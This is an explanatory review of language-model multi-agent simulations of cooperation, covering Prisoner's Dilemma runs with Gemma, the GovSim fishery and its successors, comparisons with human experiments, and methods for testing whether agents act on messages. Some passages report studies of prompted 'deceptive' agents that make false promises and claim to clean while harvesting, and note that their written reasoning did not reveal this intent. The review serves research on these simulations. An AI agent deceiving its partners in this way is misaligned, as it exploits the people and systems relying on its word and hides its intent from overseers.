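# Language-model multi-agent simulations: what they add to earlier research and how far their results generalise

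## What these simulations are, what came before them, and what they can claim

A language-model multi-agent simulation is a computer experiment in which several large language models (LLMs), often copies of the same one, share a setting, exchange messages and take actions that affect each other. Researchers give each model a role, a memory and a list of permitted actions, and a program repeatedly prompts it for its next message or action. A model set up this way is called an LLM agent. Researchers have used groups of these agents to study cooperation, bargaining, the spread of opinions, the formation of norms and the behaviour of markets. Some of their conclusions are about human societies, and others are about the AI agents that companies now use, which increasingly have to interact with one another.

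Long before language models could hold a conversation, social scientists and computer scientists were studying these subjects with human volunteers, hand-written programs and agents trained by trial and error. Anyone judging a new simulation therefore needs to know what the older methods could already do and what kind of claim a simulation can support.

### One round of a simulation

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) prints its prompts in full, and its set-up is typical enough to serve as an example. Two copies of Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model with public weights, play a repeated game against each other. Before the first round, each agent privately writes down the strategy it plans to follow. The program saves this note but never shows it to either agent, including the one that wrote it.

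Each round begins with a prompt that gives the rules (both players choose Cooperate or Defect at the same time), the points for each combination of choices, and a warning that a player may occasionally take an action it did not intend. The prompt also states that the game has a 70% chance of continuing after each round, although every game actually lasts 30 rounds. The next line describes the agent's persona. The "benevolent" agent is described as one that cares about its opponent's payoff as much as its own and does not wish to deceive. The "deceptive" agent is described as one that cares more about its own payoff and may consider misleading the opponent. A neutral agent has no motive beyond its own score. The program then adds the history of play and the opponent's latest message. The prompt ends by asking the agent to think step by step and finish with the label "ACTION:" and one word.

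The program reads that word and, one time in ten, flips it to imitate an accidental choice. A second prompt reminds the agent what it has chosen and asks for a one-sentence message to the partner. After one defection, a neutral agent wrote "I hope we can both cooperate moving forward." The program then adds both actions to the shared history, delivers the messages and starts the next round. The model retains nothing between calls, so the agent's memory is whatever text the program puts back into the prompt.

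A run is one complete simulation of thirty such rounds. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did 15 runs with messages and 15 without for every pairing of personas. In the runs without messages, they removed the message prompt and told the agents that they could not communicate.

Larger simulations keep the same loop but change the setup around it. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) simulated a social network of 100 agents. Each active agent saw recent posts from its neighbours and chose to post, repost, reply or do nothing.

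### Social dilemmas

The game in the walk-through is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used in most of this literature. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the partner does, with 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Yet two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. A social dilemma is any situation in which each party does better by defecting, whatever the others do, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Game theorists write the four payoffs as T (temptation, 5), R (reward, 3), P (punishment, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff, 0), and the dilemma requires T > R > P > S. For repeated play they usually add the condition 2R > T + S (here,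 6 > 5), so that two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns at exploiting each other.

Some papers use the term more broadly. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) requires only that R exceed both P and S, that 2R exceed T + S, and that players have a reason to defect, whether greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. This definition includes the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation pays 4 and defecting on a cooperator pays only 3. An agent that expects its partner to cooperate in a Stag Hunt does best by cooperating too, so its cooperation is not evidence of restraint.

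Groups face the same problem in two common forms. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes compact versions of both. In a public-goods game, each of n players keeps one unit or puts it into a pot, which the game multiplies by k and divides equally among the players. With four players and k = 2, a contributed unit returns two units to the group but only half a unit to the contributor. In a common-pool game, players draw on a stock that regrows. Each player gains by taking more now, but heavy use by everyone destroys the stock. In the paper's version, a full stock is permanently emptied if all players overuse it for a single round.

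A game's payoffs are a better guide than its name to whether it is a dilemma. Willis and colleagues also include a "collective risk dilemma", in which everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes, and anyone who holds back keeps 1. A player whose contribution would just reach the threshold earns 2 by contributing and 1 by refusing. That player faces no dilemma in the strict sense, only the problem of guessing what the others will do.

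### Four earlier traditions

Experimenters have studied how people choose when given payoff tables like these since the 1950s. They can vary the payoffs, the number of rounds, the size of the group and whether participants may talk, and they usually pay participants so that the stakes are real. The main advantage of these experiments is that the subjects are people. But experimenters cannot assign someone a character, erase a volunteer's memory and replay the same game, or keep ten thousand participants in an artificial economy for a year. They must also infer participants' motives.

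Rule-based agent models replace the volunteers with programs that follow hand-written rules. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for a tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. A decade earlier the economist Thomas Schelling had shown that households which move only when too few of their neighbours are like them can sort a mixed town into segregated blocks, even if none of them wants segregation. Because every rule is explicit, a modeller can change one number and know that it caused any difference in the result. Simulating large populations also takes little computing power. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out that Schelling's model became influential without replicating any particular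 community. They also list long-standing criticisms of the method, including heavy simplification and sensitivity to starting conditions. Its most fundamental limit is that the agents can do only what someone thought to include in their rules.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn together by trial and error instead of following hand-written rules, and their rewards depend on what all of them do. In the Gathering game of Leibo and colleagues, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the other player for a while after two hits. Hitting earns no reward in itself, and nobody programmed the agents to be aggressive. After 40 million steps of training, they fired often where apples were scarce and less where apples were plentiful.

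The same paper also describes a second game, Wolfpack, in which two hunters both score if they are close together when one catches the prey. In both games, the table of payoffs for cooperative and defecting policies was a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a change that encouraged cooperation in one game discouraged it in the other. Two situations can share a payoff table and still respond in opposite ways to the same change, because the table leaves out how cooperation unfolds over time.

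*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) turned this tradition into a test. Agents train in a "substrate", a small world with its own map and physics, and are then tested in it with partners they never met in training. The suite has over 80 such test scenarios, including one in which someone must clean a river so that everybody's berries grow. What agents learn in one substrate does not carry over to another. The agents also cannot talk, and the paper names communication and language as the largest area of research it leaves out.

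A fourth line of work, emergent communication, took up that subject. Agents start with meaningless symbols and may settle on a code because a shared task rewards them for understanding each other. *Emergent Language* (2024) surveys the field. Researchers can vary the task, the capacity of the channel and the make-up of the population, and watch a convention form. But a code that agents invent to pick out one picture among several has no words for promises, excuses or fairness. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) observes that most of this work assumes simple agents learning from scratch, and instead starts with models that can already use a human language. When prompted to do so, these models developed their own variants of it, some of which outside observers found hard to interpret.

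### What natural language changes

LLM agents come with language and a good deal of general knowledge. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) name two obstacles that held back earlier simulations: it was hard to check whether behaviour was realistic, and simulating whole societies took a lot of computation. They argue that agents which talk, draw on background knowledge and take on distinct personas are easier to compare with people. Older methods offered either free conversation or close experimental control, but with LLM agents a researcher can let participants talk as freely as volunteers in a laboratory and still assign their characters, reset their memories and replay the game with the communication channel closed.

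One drawback is that the model was trained on text about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it may repeat a textbook result instead of producing its own. Another is that the wording of the prompt can affect the result. Ye and colleagues changed one model's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points just by laying out the same persona differently.

Agents' written reasoning can also reveal less about their choices than it appears to. Tirapongprasert and colleagues trained a classifier on the private reasoning of their deceptive agents to test whether the text distinguished promises the agents meant to keep from promises they meant to break. The classifier did no better than chance. A second classifier, which used the model's internal activations, separated the two perfectly, although the comparison rests on only 25 rounds of intended cooperation out of 1,261. If this result holds up, researchers who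 explain a simulation by quoting the agents' stated reasons may be relying on text that had little to do with the agents' choices.

### People or AI agents: the two targets

The target of a conclusion is the real population and setting it is about. Conclusions from LLM simulations have two possible targets, which require different evidence.

Some studies use agents as proxies for individual people and interpret the outcome at the level of the group, as *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) describes. Their evidence has to include human data and match the level of the claim. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) argues that a model may reproduce the overall course of a human group's behaviour and still be inadequate for explaining its causes or designing an intervention. Suppose half of a human group always cooperates and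 half never does, while every simulated agent tosses a coin. Both groups cooperate 50% of the time, but a campaign aimed at waverers would work only on the simulated group, because the human group has no waverers.

This problem arises in practice because LLM agents tend to resemble each other, a tendency Wu and colleagues call the "average persona". Most of the 21 simulation studies they reviewed compared their results with some real-world benchmark, but fewer than half examined how much the agents varied. Most of those found less variety than among people.

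In the other kind of study, the simulated agents are samples of the AI agents being studied. Willis and colleagues consider assistants that act for different users and share a service with limited capacity, where each can take as much as possible or hold back. The relevant test is whether the simulated agents match the deployed ones in model, instructions, tools, incentives and partners, not whether they behave like people. Willis and colleagues asked three models to write a total of 9,216 strategies in plain language and then translate them into code, reasoning that users will give general directions and leave the details to the assistant. This design matches one form of deployment reasonably well, but it matches less well assistants that deliberate afresh at every step or can negotiate with each other. The three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) are also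 among their makers' smaller, cheaper ones.

The same observation can count against a study of people and in favour of a study of AI agents. If 100 copies of one model behave almost identically, they are a poor sample of a town but may be a fair sample of 100 customers' assistants running on that model. A paper that does not name its target is therefore hard to assess. Ye and colleagues make their target clear by restricting their argument to human-like agents and excluding systems built to complete tasks. Tirapongprasert and colleagues draw lessons for deploying multi-agent systems, so their target is AI agents, and evidence that Gemma plays as people do would not support those lessons.

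### Construct and external validity

Two older terms from the social sciences cover most of what can go wrong between a simulation and its target.

A measure has construct validity if it captures the thing it is named after. Suppose a study measures cooperativeness as the share of rounds in which an agent answers "Cooperate". The agent might choose that word because it sounds agreeable, or because it expects to gain by it later. The names of experimental conditions need the same scrutiny. The "benevolent" agents of Tirapongprasert and colleagues intended to cooperate in only 28% of rounds without messages and 33% of rounds with them, so the label describes their prompt better than their behaviour. According to van Duijn and colleagues, the problem grows in group studies, where words such as "team work" and "discussion" carry human connotations that the simulation may not warrant. Fluent dialogue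 makes such words tempting, but *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) argues that believable conversation does not establish that a simulation has construct validity as a model of human decisions.

External validity is whether a result holds outside the setting where it was found. A study can measure exactly what it claims to measure and still lack external validity. Gathering and Wolfpack share a payoff table, yet a conclusion about cooperation drawn from one would have been wrong about the other. Melting Pot tests one part of external validity by pairing agents with unfamiliar partners in a familiar environment. It does not test whether results from a berry-collecting gridworld hold in any other setting.

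### What a study can contribute

The most ambitious contribution is a phenomenon that none of the four older traditions had shown. Tirapongprasert and colleagues may have found one in their second experiment, a four-player game of cleaning and harvesting. A deceptive agent playing with three benevolent ones earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 when everyone could send them, largely because it claimed to be cleaning while it harvested. Whether this is new depends on what decades of research on people who talk before they choose has found, so the simulation alone cannot settle it.

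A replication repeats a known result with LLM agents in the original roles. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) replaces the hand-written household rule in Schelling's segregation model with a language model and changes nothing else, so any difference in the results must come from that replacement. The aim is to isolate its effect, not to fix a flaw in Schelling's model. Such work is worth doing because it tests the method, though it reveals little about cities.

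Other studies measure how particular models behave. For each of three models, Willis and colleagues report the total welfare achieved when its selfish and public-spirited strategies interact in various proportions, and they find large differences between models. Such results don't have to reveal a new phenomenon to be useful, but they go out of date as companies replace their models.

Finally, a study may offer an instrument. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, applied Melting Pot's idea to agents that use natural language. Contestants built agents using public scenarios, such as haggling and organising a strike, and the organisers scored them on scenarios the contestants had not seen. Whether an instrument's scores predict anything outside the test matters more than the ranking from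 its first use.

### How strong a claim is

Ye and colleagues sort claims by strength. An exploratory probe suggests a hypothesis or illustrates a possible dynamic. A mechanism claim concerns why an outcome arises. A policy claim concerns what would happen if somebody intervened, and it needs the most evidence because readers may take a simulated effect for a forecast. The stronger the claim, the more widely they ask researchers to check that the result survives reasonable changes to the set-up.

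Others set stricter limits. Taillandier and colleagues accept language models in serious games and, with conditions, in exploration. For explaining causes, they would allow language models only as small components of a rule-based model whose workings a reader can inspect, and they regard precise forecasts as unsupported. Wu and colleagues would limit claims to broad group-level patterns when the agents vary too little. All three positions concern simulations of people. When the simulation is meant to represent AI agents, there is much less reason to require explicit rules around the language model, because its own behaviour is what is being studied.

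Tirapongprasert and colleagues illustrate the difference in strength when they conclude that communication "amplifies an agent's underlying disposition". They don't specify a model or game in that sentence, and the "disposition" is a line or two they wrote into the prompt. The claim is too broad even for their own data, because the deceptive agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma almost always defected, with or without messages, so there was little for communication to amplify.

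An exploratory version of the claim could read: "In repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas between copies of Gemma-3-12B, neutral agents returned to cooperation after mutual defection more often when they could send messages than when they could not (22% of the time against 9%)." The data support this claim. A version that doesn't name the model would need results from at least one other model.

One claim about mechanism is that messages restore cooperation because they let an agent tell a partner's slip from a deliberate defection. There is some support for this. Knowing a neutral agent's message reduced the uncertainty about its next action by 0.49 bits, where a full bit would settle a yes-or-no choice, while knowing a deceptive agent's message reduced it by only 0.02 bits. But this correlation does not show that the partner acted on the messages. Switching off the random slips would test the claim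 directly, since messages should then lose much of their effect if the claim is right. Delivering messages taken from a different game would also test it directly, because agents would still receive messages, but ones with no information about the current game.

A policy claim would be that operators whose agents share a resource should restrict messages between them, because messages help free riders. Supporting this claim would require evidence about the models, tools and incentives of the systems in question, including whether their agents can identify and exclude a cheat, which the simulated agents could not do. Even within the simulation, the results do not settle whether to restrict messages. When messages were allowed, each of the three benevolent agents earned less per round (1.38, down from 2.14), but the group earned more (11.27, up from 10.18), so an operator who cared only about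 total output would allow them.

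## Comparing a result with earlier research on cooperation and communication

A precise, well-supported claim can still be something researchers have known for decades. They have studied both cooperation and the effect of talking on it in experiments with people, so a simulation of either has many possible precedents.

A reader can find out what a simulation adds by first describing it as a game: who the players are, what they can do, what they earn, what they know at each point and how long play lasts. The next step is to find the earlier result with the most similar game and write down what it predicts for the simulation. Only what this prediction doesn't explain counts as new. The first step is easy to skip because a story about fishermen or factory owners makes the underlying game, and therefore its precedents, hard to see. The same steps work for games that aren't dilemmas, such as the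 naming game, in which agents try to settle on a shared label.

GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, makes a good worked example because it has a simple structure and many successors.

### GovSim written as a game

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) puts five LLM agents beside a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and each ton earns it $1,000. The program carries out all five choices at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish one ton at a time at random. A "mayor" then announces what everyone caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses for good. A run lasts at most 12 months, but the instructions mention only income over "many months",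 so the agents do not know when the game will end.

Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds share a pasture, and in the other, factory owners pollute a river.

The sustainable threshold is the largest total catch that leaves next month's stock no smaller than this month's. If the stock is h and the group takes x, the remainder h − x doubles, so the catch is sustainable if 2(h − x) ≥ h, or x ≤ h/2. For a full lake of 100 tons, the limit is 50 tons for the group, or 10 tons for each of the five agents. If each agent takes 12 tons, only 2 tons over the limit, the group takes 60 and the remaining 40 tons grow back to 80. The same catch in the second month leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40, and the agents empty the lake in the third.

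Five agents can avoid this if each takes a tenth of the current stock, rounded down. Together they never take more than half the fish, so the stock never shrinks. Starting from a full lake, each catches 10 tons a month and 120 tons in a year, which is the highest sustainable yield. Agents can follow this rule without using language or modelling the other players.

Agents trained by trial and error can also preserve the lake. *Kant-Q* (2026) rebuilds the fishery for simple learners that store the value of each action in a table. Learners rewarded for the group's total catch preserved the lake for all 12 months and averaged 113 tons each, though they shared the fish unequally. A method that learns one action for everybody reached the maximum of 120 tons each. A study could run other baselines, but these two show that preserving the lake is not in itself evidence of negotiation or moral reasoning.

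The rule works only if every agent follows it. Within a single month, the fishery is a strict social dilemma, because a larger catch earns more whatever the others do. Over many months it is not, because an agent's best choice depends on what the others do. If the other four follow the rule, the fifth can take the remaining 60 tons at once and end the game, or take 10 tons a month and be ahead by the seventh month. But if the others are about to empty the lake, it gains nothing by holding back. Both restraint and overfishing can therefore sustain themselves, as in a Stag Hunt. Game theory does not predict which will occur, so a useful prediction has to come from experiments.

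*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) sets expectations in advance in another way. It calculates how a planner acting for the whole group would manage the paper's own shared resource and how users would behave with open access and no cooperation, then compares LLM agents with both.

### What the 2024 study found

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, with five runs per model in each scenario. Most of the smaller models emptied the lake in the first month. Their average gain of 20 tons per agent is the lake's whole stock divided among five agents. The agents cannot talk until after the first harvest, so these collapses are not evidence of how well they negotiate. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) removes this problem in its own version of the fishery by adding a round of talk before anyone fishes.

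The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for 12 months in 8 of 15 runs (53.3%), but the successful runs were spread very unevenly across the scenarios.

| Runs that lasted 12 months | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 53.3% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40.0% |

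Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier than the pasture because an agent has to track only the fish, whereas a shepherd has to track both sheep and grass. That may explain the results of the two GPT-4 models, but Claude-3 Opus did better with the pasture.

The effect of talking was tested by removing the chat for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs. Over-usage, the share of individual catches above the sustainable level, rose by about 22 percentage points. This increase is the basis for the paper's claim that communication is critical. The effect on survival was much weaker. Groups without the chat lasted one month less on average, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.109), and the drop in their earnings was even less certain (p = 0.398).

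The averages also combine opposite effects. In the pollution scenario, GPT-4o lasted 9.2 months with talk and 2.4 without. In the fishery, it survived all 12 months either way, and Qwen-110B lasted longer without talk (10.2 months) than with it (6.6). The evidence supports the claim that talk made these models more restrained, but not that they generally needed it to survive.

The study's other intervention was a "universalisation" prompt, named after the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. It added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. With this prompt, average survival rose by four months and average gain by 29 tons.

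However, the sentence both prompts the agent to think about everybody and gives it the sustainable catch, which the program fills in. Claude-3 Haiku worked out that number correctly in only 3% of separate test questions about the fishery. With the sentence added, it went from emptying the lake in the first month to surviving in every run. Being given the number may have been enough to produce that improvement.

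Llama-3-70B's result is harder to explain this way. The model answered 76% of the same questions correctly, yet it emptied the lake in the first month unless its prompt included the sentence. Testing two more prompts would separate the explanations. One would give the sustainable catch without mentioning everybody, and the other would include the question "What if everyone did this?" without giving a number.

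### The reproduction and newer models

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery simulation with three runs per model. As in the original study, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o survived every run, and the smaller models collapsed within two months. The universalisation prompt again enabled several of the smaller models to survive, including GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B. Among the newly tested models, DeepSeek-V3 survived without the prompt and GPT-4o-mini survived only with it. The reproduction confirms the original fishery results, but it does not cover the pasture or the river, where the best models had most of their failures.

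Its most informative addition is a scenario with the same mathematics as the fishery but a different story, in which agents share a house and must clear away trash before it becomes unlivable. Eight of eleven models survived every run, compared with only three in the fishery. Piatti and colleagues had attributed most collapses to an inability to work out the long-term effects of greedy actions. That inability cannot fully explain the collapses if the same model fails in the fishery but succeeds in the shared house.

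Curvo and colleagues suggest that the agents may be averse to losses, or may have learned from their training data to take turns at household chores. *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle* (1995), an experiment with people by the economist James Andreoni, suggests another possibility. Participants played one of two versions of a game with identical payoffs, one describing contributing as a benefit to others and the other describing not contributing as a harm to them. People cooperated about twice as much in the first version. Removing trash benefits housemates, while catching fish harms other fishermen, so Andreoni's result predicts the direction of the difference between the two scenarios. It does not predict a difference large enough to turn consistent failure into consistent success.

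Newer models can still fail. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran each of the three original scenarios 50 times with Qwen3.5-35B and without chat. With an ordinary reasoning prompt, groups lasted an average of 46.5% of the 12 rounds in the fishery, 21.3% in the pasture and 11.7% in the pollution scenario.

Asking the agents to predict one another's behaviour raised the average across scenarios only from 26.5% to 32.2%. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first, which the game allows. A different prompt template, which had each agent work out whether the resource was contested and how to divide it, raised the average to 85.2%. The model could therefore preserve the resource without the agents talking, but it did so reliably only when the prompt led it through the problem.

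Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models in a fishery with chat, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The group reached round 12 in 72.5% of the 40 runs. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 53.3%, because Rehm used only a fishery, where GPT-4o had already survived every run in 2024, and added a rule that each agent must have 7 tons a month or starve. Only 52.5% of the runs reached the end without anyone starving. The eight models were also mostly smaller or older than the strongest available at the time, so these results do not show how the best models of 2026 would do in the original three scenarios.

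Other successors to GovSim change the rules of the game. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) notes that all GovSim agents have the same role and the same rights to the resource, and studies what happens when one agent is allowed to seize everything that is left.

### What people do on a commons

The classic human comparison is *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), by Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner. Groups of eight divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource whose return fell as the group used it more. In the version with large endowments, groups that could not talk earned about 21% of the maximum surplus from the resource. One opportunity to talk raised this to about 55%, and repeated opportunities to about 73%.

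The "sword" in the title is a system of fines. Groups that could fine members but not talk earned about 37% of the maximum, or only 9% after subtracting the costs of fining. Groups that talked and chose their own system of fines earned about 90% after those costs.

In these experiments the resource reset every round, so nobody could destroy it. *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (2010), by Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, is a closer match to GovSim. In that study, groups of five harvested an on-screen resource that regrew but could run out. Groups that could not communicate depleted it quickly, and groups that could communicate harvested more.

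Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, show how general the effect is. David Sally's *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995) covers experiments from 1958 to 1992 and found that communication raised cooperation by about 45 percentage points in one-round games and about 40 in repeated ones. Daniel Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) reports an average difference of about one standard deviation between groups with and without communication (d = 1.01). The effect was much larger for face-to-face discussion (d = 1.21) than for written messages (d = 0.46). LLM agents exchange text, so the figure for written messages is the fairer comparison.

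According to *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), discussion works largely because it leads people to make commitments that they then honour.

Much of GovSim's main result therefore repeats what earlier research found in people. People who cannot talk also ruin resources that they could have preserved, and talking makes them more restrained. As a study of human society, the simulation adds little on either point. Its evidence that talking helps is also weaker than the human evidence, because it found a clear effect on over-usage but not on earnings or survival. The five agents in each original run were copies of one model with minimal randomness, so they probably varied less than five strangers would.

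GovSim did add evidence that the leading models of 2024 differed greatly in how well they preserved a shared resource, and that a single sentence could change the outcome. The reproduction added that a different story with the same mathematics could also change it. These findings are useful to anyone who plans to give AI agents control of a shared resource.

We can also ask what GovSim's successors add to earlier research. Rehm let the agents write laws as computer code and vote on them. In the standard fishery, the share of runs that reached the end without starvation rose from 52.5% to 75.0%, but the effect is uncertain (p = 0.211 after correction for the number of tests). Human experiments on self-chosen fines had already suggested a similar benefit.

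A second result from the same study holds up better. When the lake could no longer feed everyone, some agents proposed laws that would expel a member. In a controlled replay of one such law, the agents approved it 8.3% of the time if a preview named the victim and 54.7% of the time if the removal would happen in a later round. Psychologists have long known that people react more strongly to an identified victim than to an anonymous one, but this explains only a small part of the gap. Rehm also tested an immediate removal whose preview gave only the number of victims. Agents approved it 15.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% when the preview named the victim and 55.0% when the removal was delayed. Hiding the name therefore accounts for about 6 points of the difference. The other 40 come from the delay and need a new explanation.

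### What theory predicts about cheap talk

Economists call messages cheap talk when sending them doesn't commit anyone to anything or change anyone's payoffs. The chat in GovSim is cheap talk because an agent can promise to take 10 tons and then take 30.

In theory, such messages can always fail to carry information. If senders choose their words without regard to their plans, receivers do best to ignore the messages, and if receivers ignore the messages, senders have no reason to match their words to their plans. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Messages can carry information when the players' interests overlap enough. In a Stag Hunt, a player who plans to cooperate wants the partner to know it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, every player wants the partner to cooperate, including a player who plans to defect, so a promise to cooperate reveals nothing. The theory therefore predicts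 that talk will make no difference in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

Sally's 45-point effect shows that people do not behave as the theory predicts. A study that compares its agents only with the theory may therefore present a familiar human pattern as a surprise.

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) let four different models exchange one word each before a Stag Hunt. Cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7%. Theory and human evidence both predict an increase, so the result mainly confirms that these models can use a simple signal.

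In Madmoun and Lahlou's second experiment, a public-goods game where players could pay to punish each other, talk raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered average payoffs from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. They report that agents which signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner found the reverse in their commons experiments, where people who could both talk and fine each other did better even after costs. The games differ in several ways, so the contrast may not reflect a real difference between models and people, but it is worth testing both in the same experiment.

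When Madmoun and Lahlou raised the multiplier on contributions from 1.6 to 4, everyone who could talk contributed everything, and payoffs also rose. If the four players split the pot equally, as is usual, a multiplier of 4 means that players get back everything they contribute, so they lose nothing by contributing and no longer face a dilemma.

Cooperation may depend as much on who can hear a message as on whether agents can send one. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), average cooperation rose from 59% in silence to 92% when agents could send public messages. With private messages only, it averaged 70%, and Gemini's cooperation fell from 55.5% to 31.5%. The public result follows the human pattern. The private result might be new, but claiming so would first require a search for human experiments on side deals.

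Tirapongprasert and colleagues observed a free rider that claimed to be cleaning while it harvested. This result also has a partial precedent in research on people. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) cites experiments in which people gave too much weight to messages from biased senders.

### Testing whether agents act on messages

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) shows why a change in agents' behaviour when they can talk may not be due to what they said to each other. It distinguishes positive signalling, in which a sender's messages are related to what it has observed or will do, from positive listening, in which messages change what the receiver does. In the paper's experiments with trained agents, messages predicted the sender's own actions, yet scrambling the messages made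 little difference to the rewards. The same network produced both the messages and the actions, so the two were related even though the receivers did not respond to the messages.

LLM agents can easily produce the same pattern. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of Tirapongprasert and colleagues, a neutral agent's message carried 0.49 bits of information about its next action. Each agent's prompt already included its own choice when it wrote its message, so this result is evidence only of signalling.

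To test for listening, a researcher has to change the message and hold everything else constant. The procedure is to stop a recorded game just before a decision, keep the rules and history in the prompt, replace the partner's latest message and compare the receiver's choices. There are several possible replacements:

- A blank removes the message. If behaviour stays the same, the receiver was not using it. If behaviour changes, the cause could be the content or merely the presence of extra text.
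- Filler of similar length, such as a sentence about the weather, shows how much of the change comes from the extra text.
- A shuffled message is a real one from another game. It keeps the usual style and vocabulary but removes any information about this partner. It should come from the same round and follow the same recent moves, since otherwise the receiver may react to a contradiction, such as thanks for cooperation that never happened.

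Lorè and colleagues ran a test of this sort on four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured how often agents switched between two actions from one round to the next, not how often they cooperated. Over whole games, messages reduced switching from 63.8% to 18.9%. They then replayed recorded decisions with different messages and calculated the expected switching from the model's action probabilities.

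For Qwen 2.5, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. Unrelated text reduced it by 7.4 points, but the same text labelled as the partner's message increased it by 8.2 points, so the content clearly mattered, and so did the label. For Falcon 3, the real message reduced switching by 4.4 points, no more than unrelated text did (4.8 points). The same text labelled as the partner's message slightly increased switching, by 0.5 points. If the researchers had compared only the real message with no message, they would have attributed to the partner's words an effect that unrelated, unlabelled text could also produce.

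In another condition, the researchers showed Qwen agents their own messages labelled as their partner's. Expected switching fell by 13.1 points, as much as it did with the partner's real messages. Qwen therefore responded to the content of the message, but that content did not have to come from the partner. This may be because copies of the same model tend to write similar things.

Blanking also has a weakness, because it does not remove communication when the blank already has a meaning. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) replaced every message between two trained agents with the constant 0, and their success rate fell only from 89.4% to 88.6%. The paper takes the drop as confirmation that the agents use their messages, but a change of 0.8 points is at most weak evidence that the messages helped. Moreover, 0 was one of the messages the agents normally sent, so the receiver had learned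 a response to it.

In GovSim, shuffling chats between runs could fail to show that agents respond to the discussion. In most conversations the agents agree on a limit at or below the sustainable one, which is 10 tons each for a full lake. A chat from another run would often contain the same proposal, so behaviour might not change even if every agent was following the discussion closely. A better test is to change "10 tons" to "6 tons" throughout the chat. If catches then fall towards 6, the agents are acting on what they read.

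A comparison between runs with and without communication should also keep the rest of the month the same. The chat opens with the mayor's report of everyone's catch, and afterwards each agent writes down what it should remember for its planning. If a researcher deletes the whole discussion phase, agents may lose the report and the chance to reflect as well as the messages.

Curvo and colleagues placed one GPT-4o-mini agent among four running DeepSeek-V3. It overfished in the first month, then cut its catch after the others proposed a limit. They conclude that models can influence each other through conversation, which may be right, but the agent had also learned from the mayor how little the others had caught. Repeating the run with the mayor's report but without the proposals would show which of the two changed its behaviour.

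Replaying single decisions can also miss effects that build up over a game. For Granite 3.3, access to messages reduced switching by 73.5 points over whole games, yet the latest message had almost no effect in the replays. Lorè and colleagues suggest that earlier messages, or the agent's own statements, may have steadied its choices. To test this, a researcher would have to run complete games in which every message is filler or comes from another game, and compare them with games that use the real messages.

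## Checking whether the model already knows the game

Earlier research can affect a simulation's result as well as its novelty. If a model's training data includes a scenario and its published outcome, the model may reproduce that outcome. Machine-learning researchers call the general problem of testing a model on material from its training data "data leakage" or "contamination".

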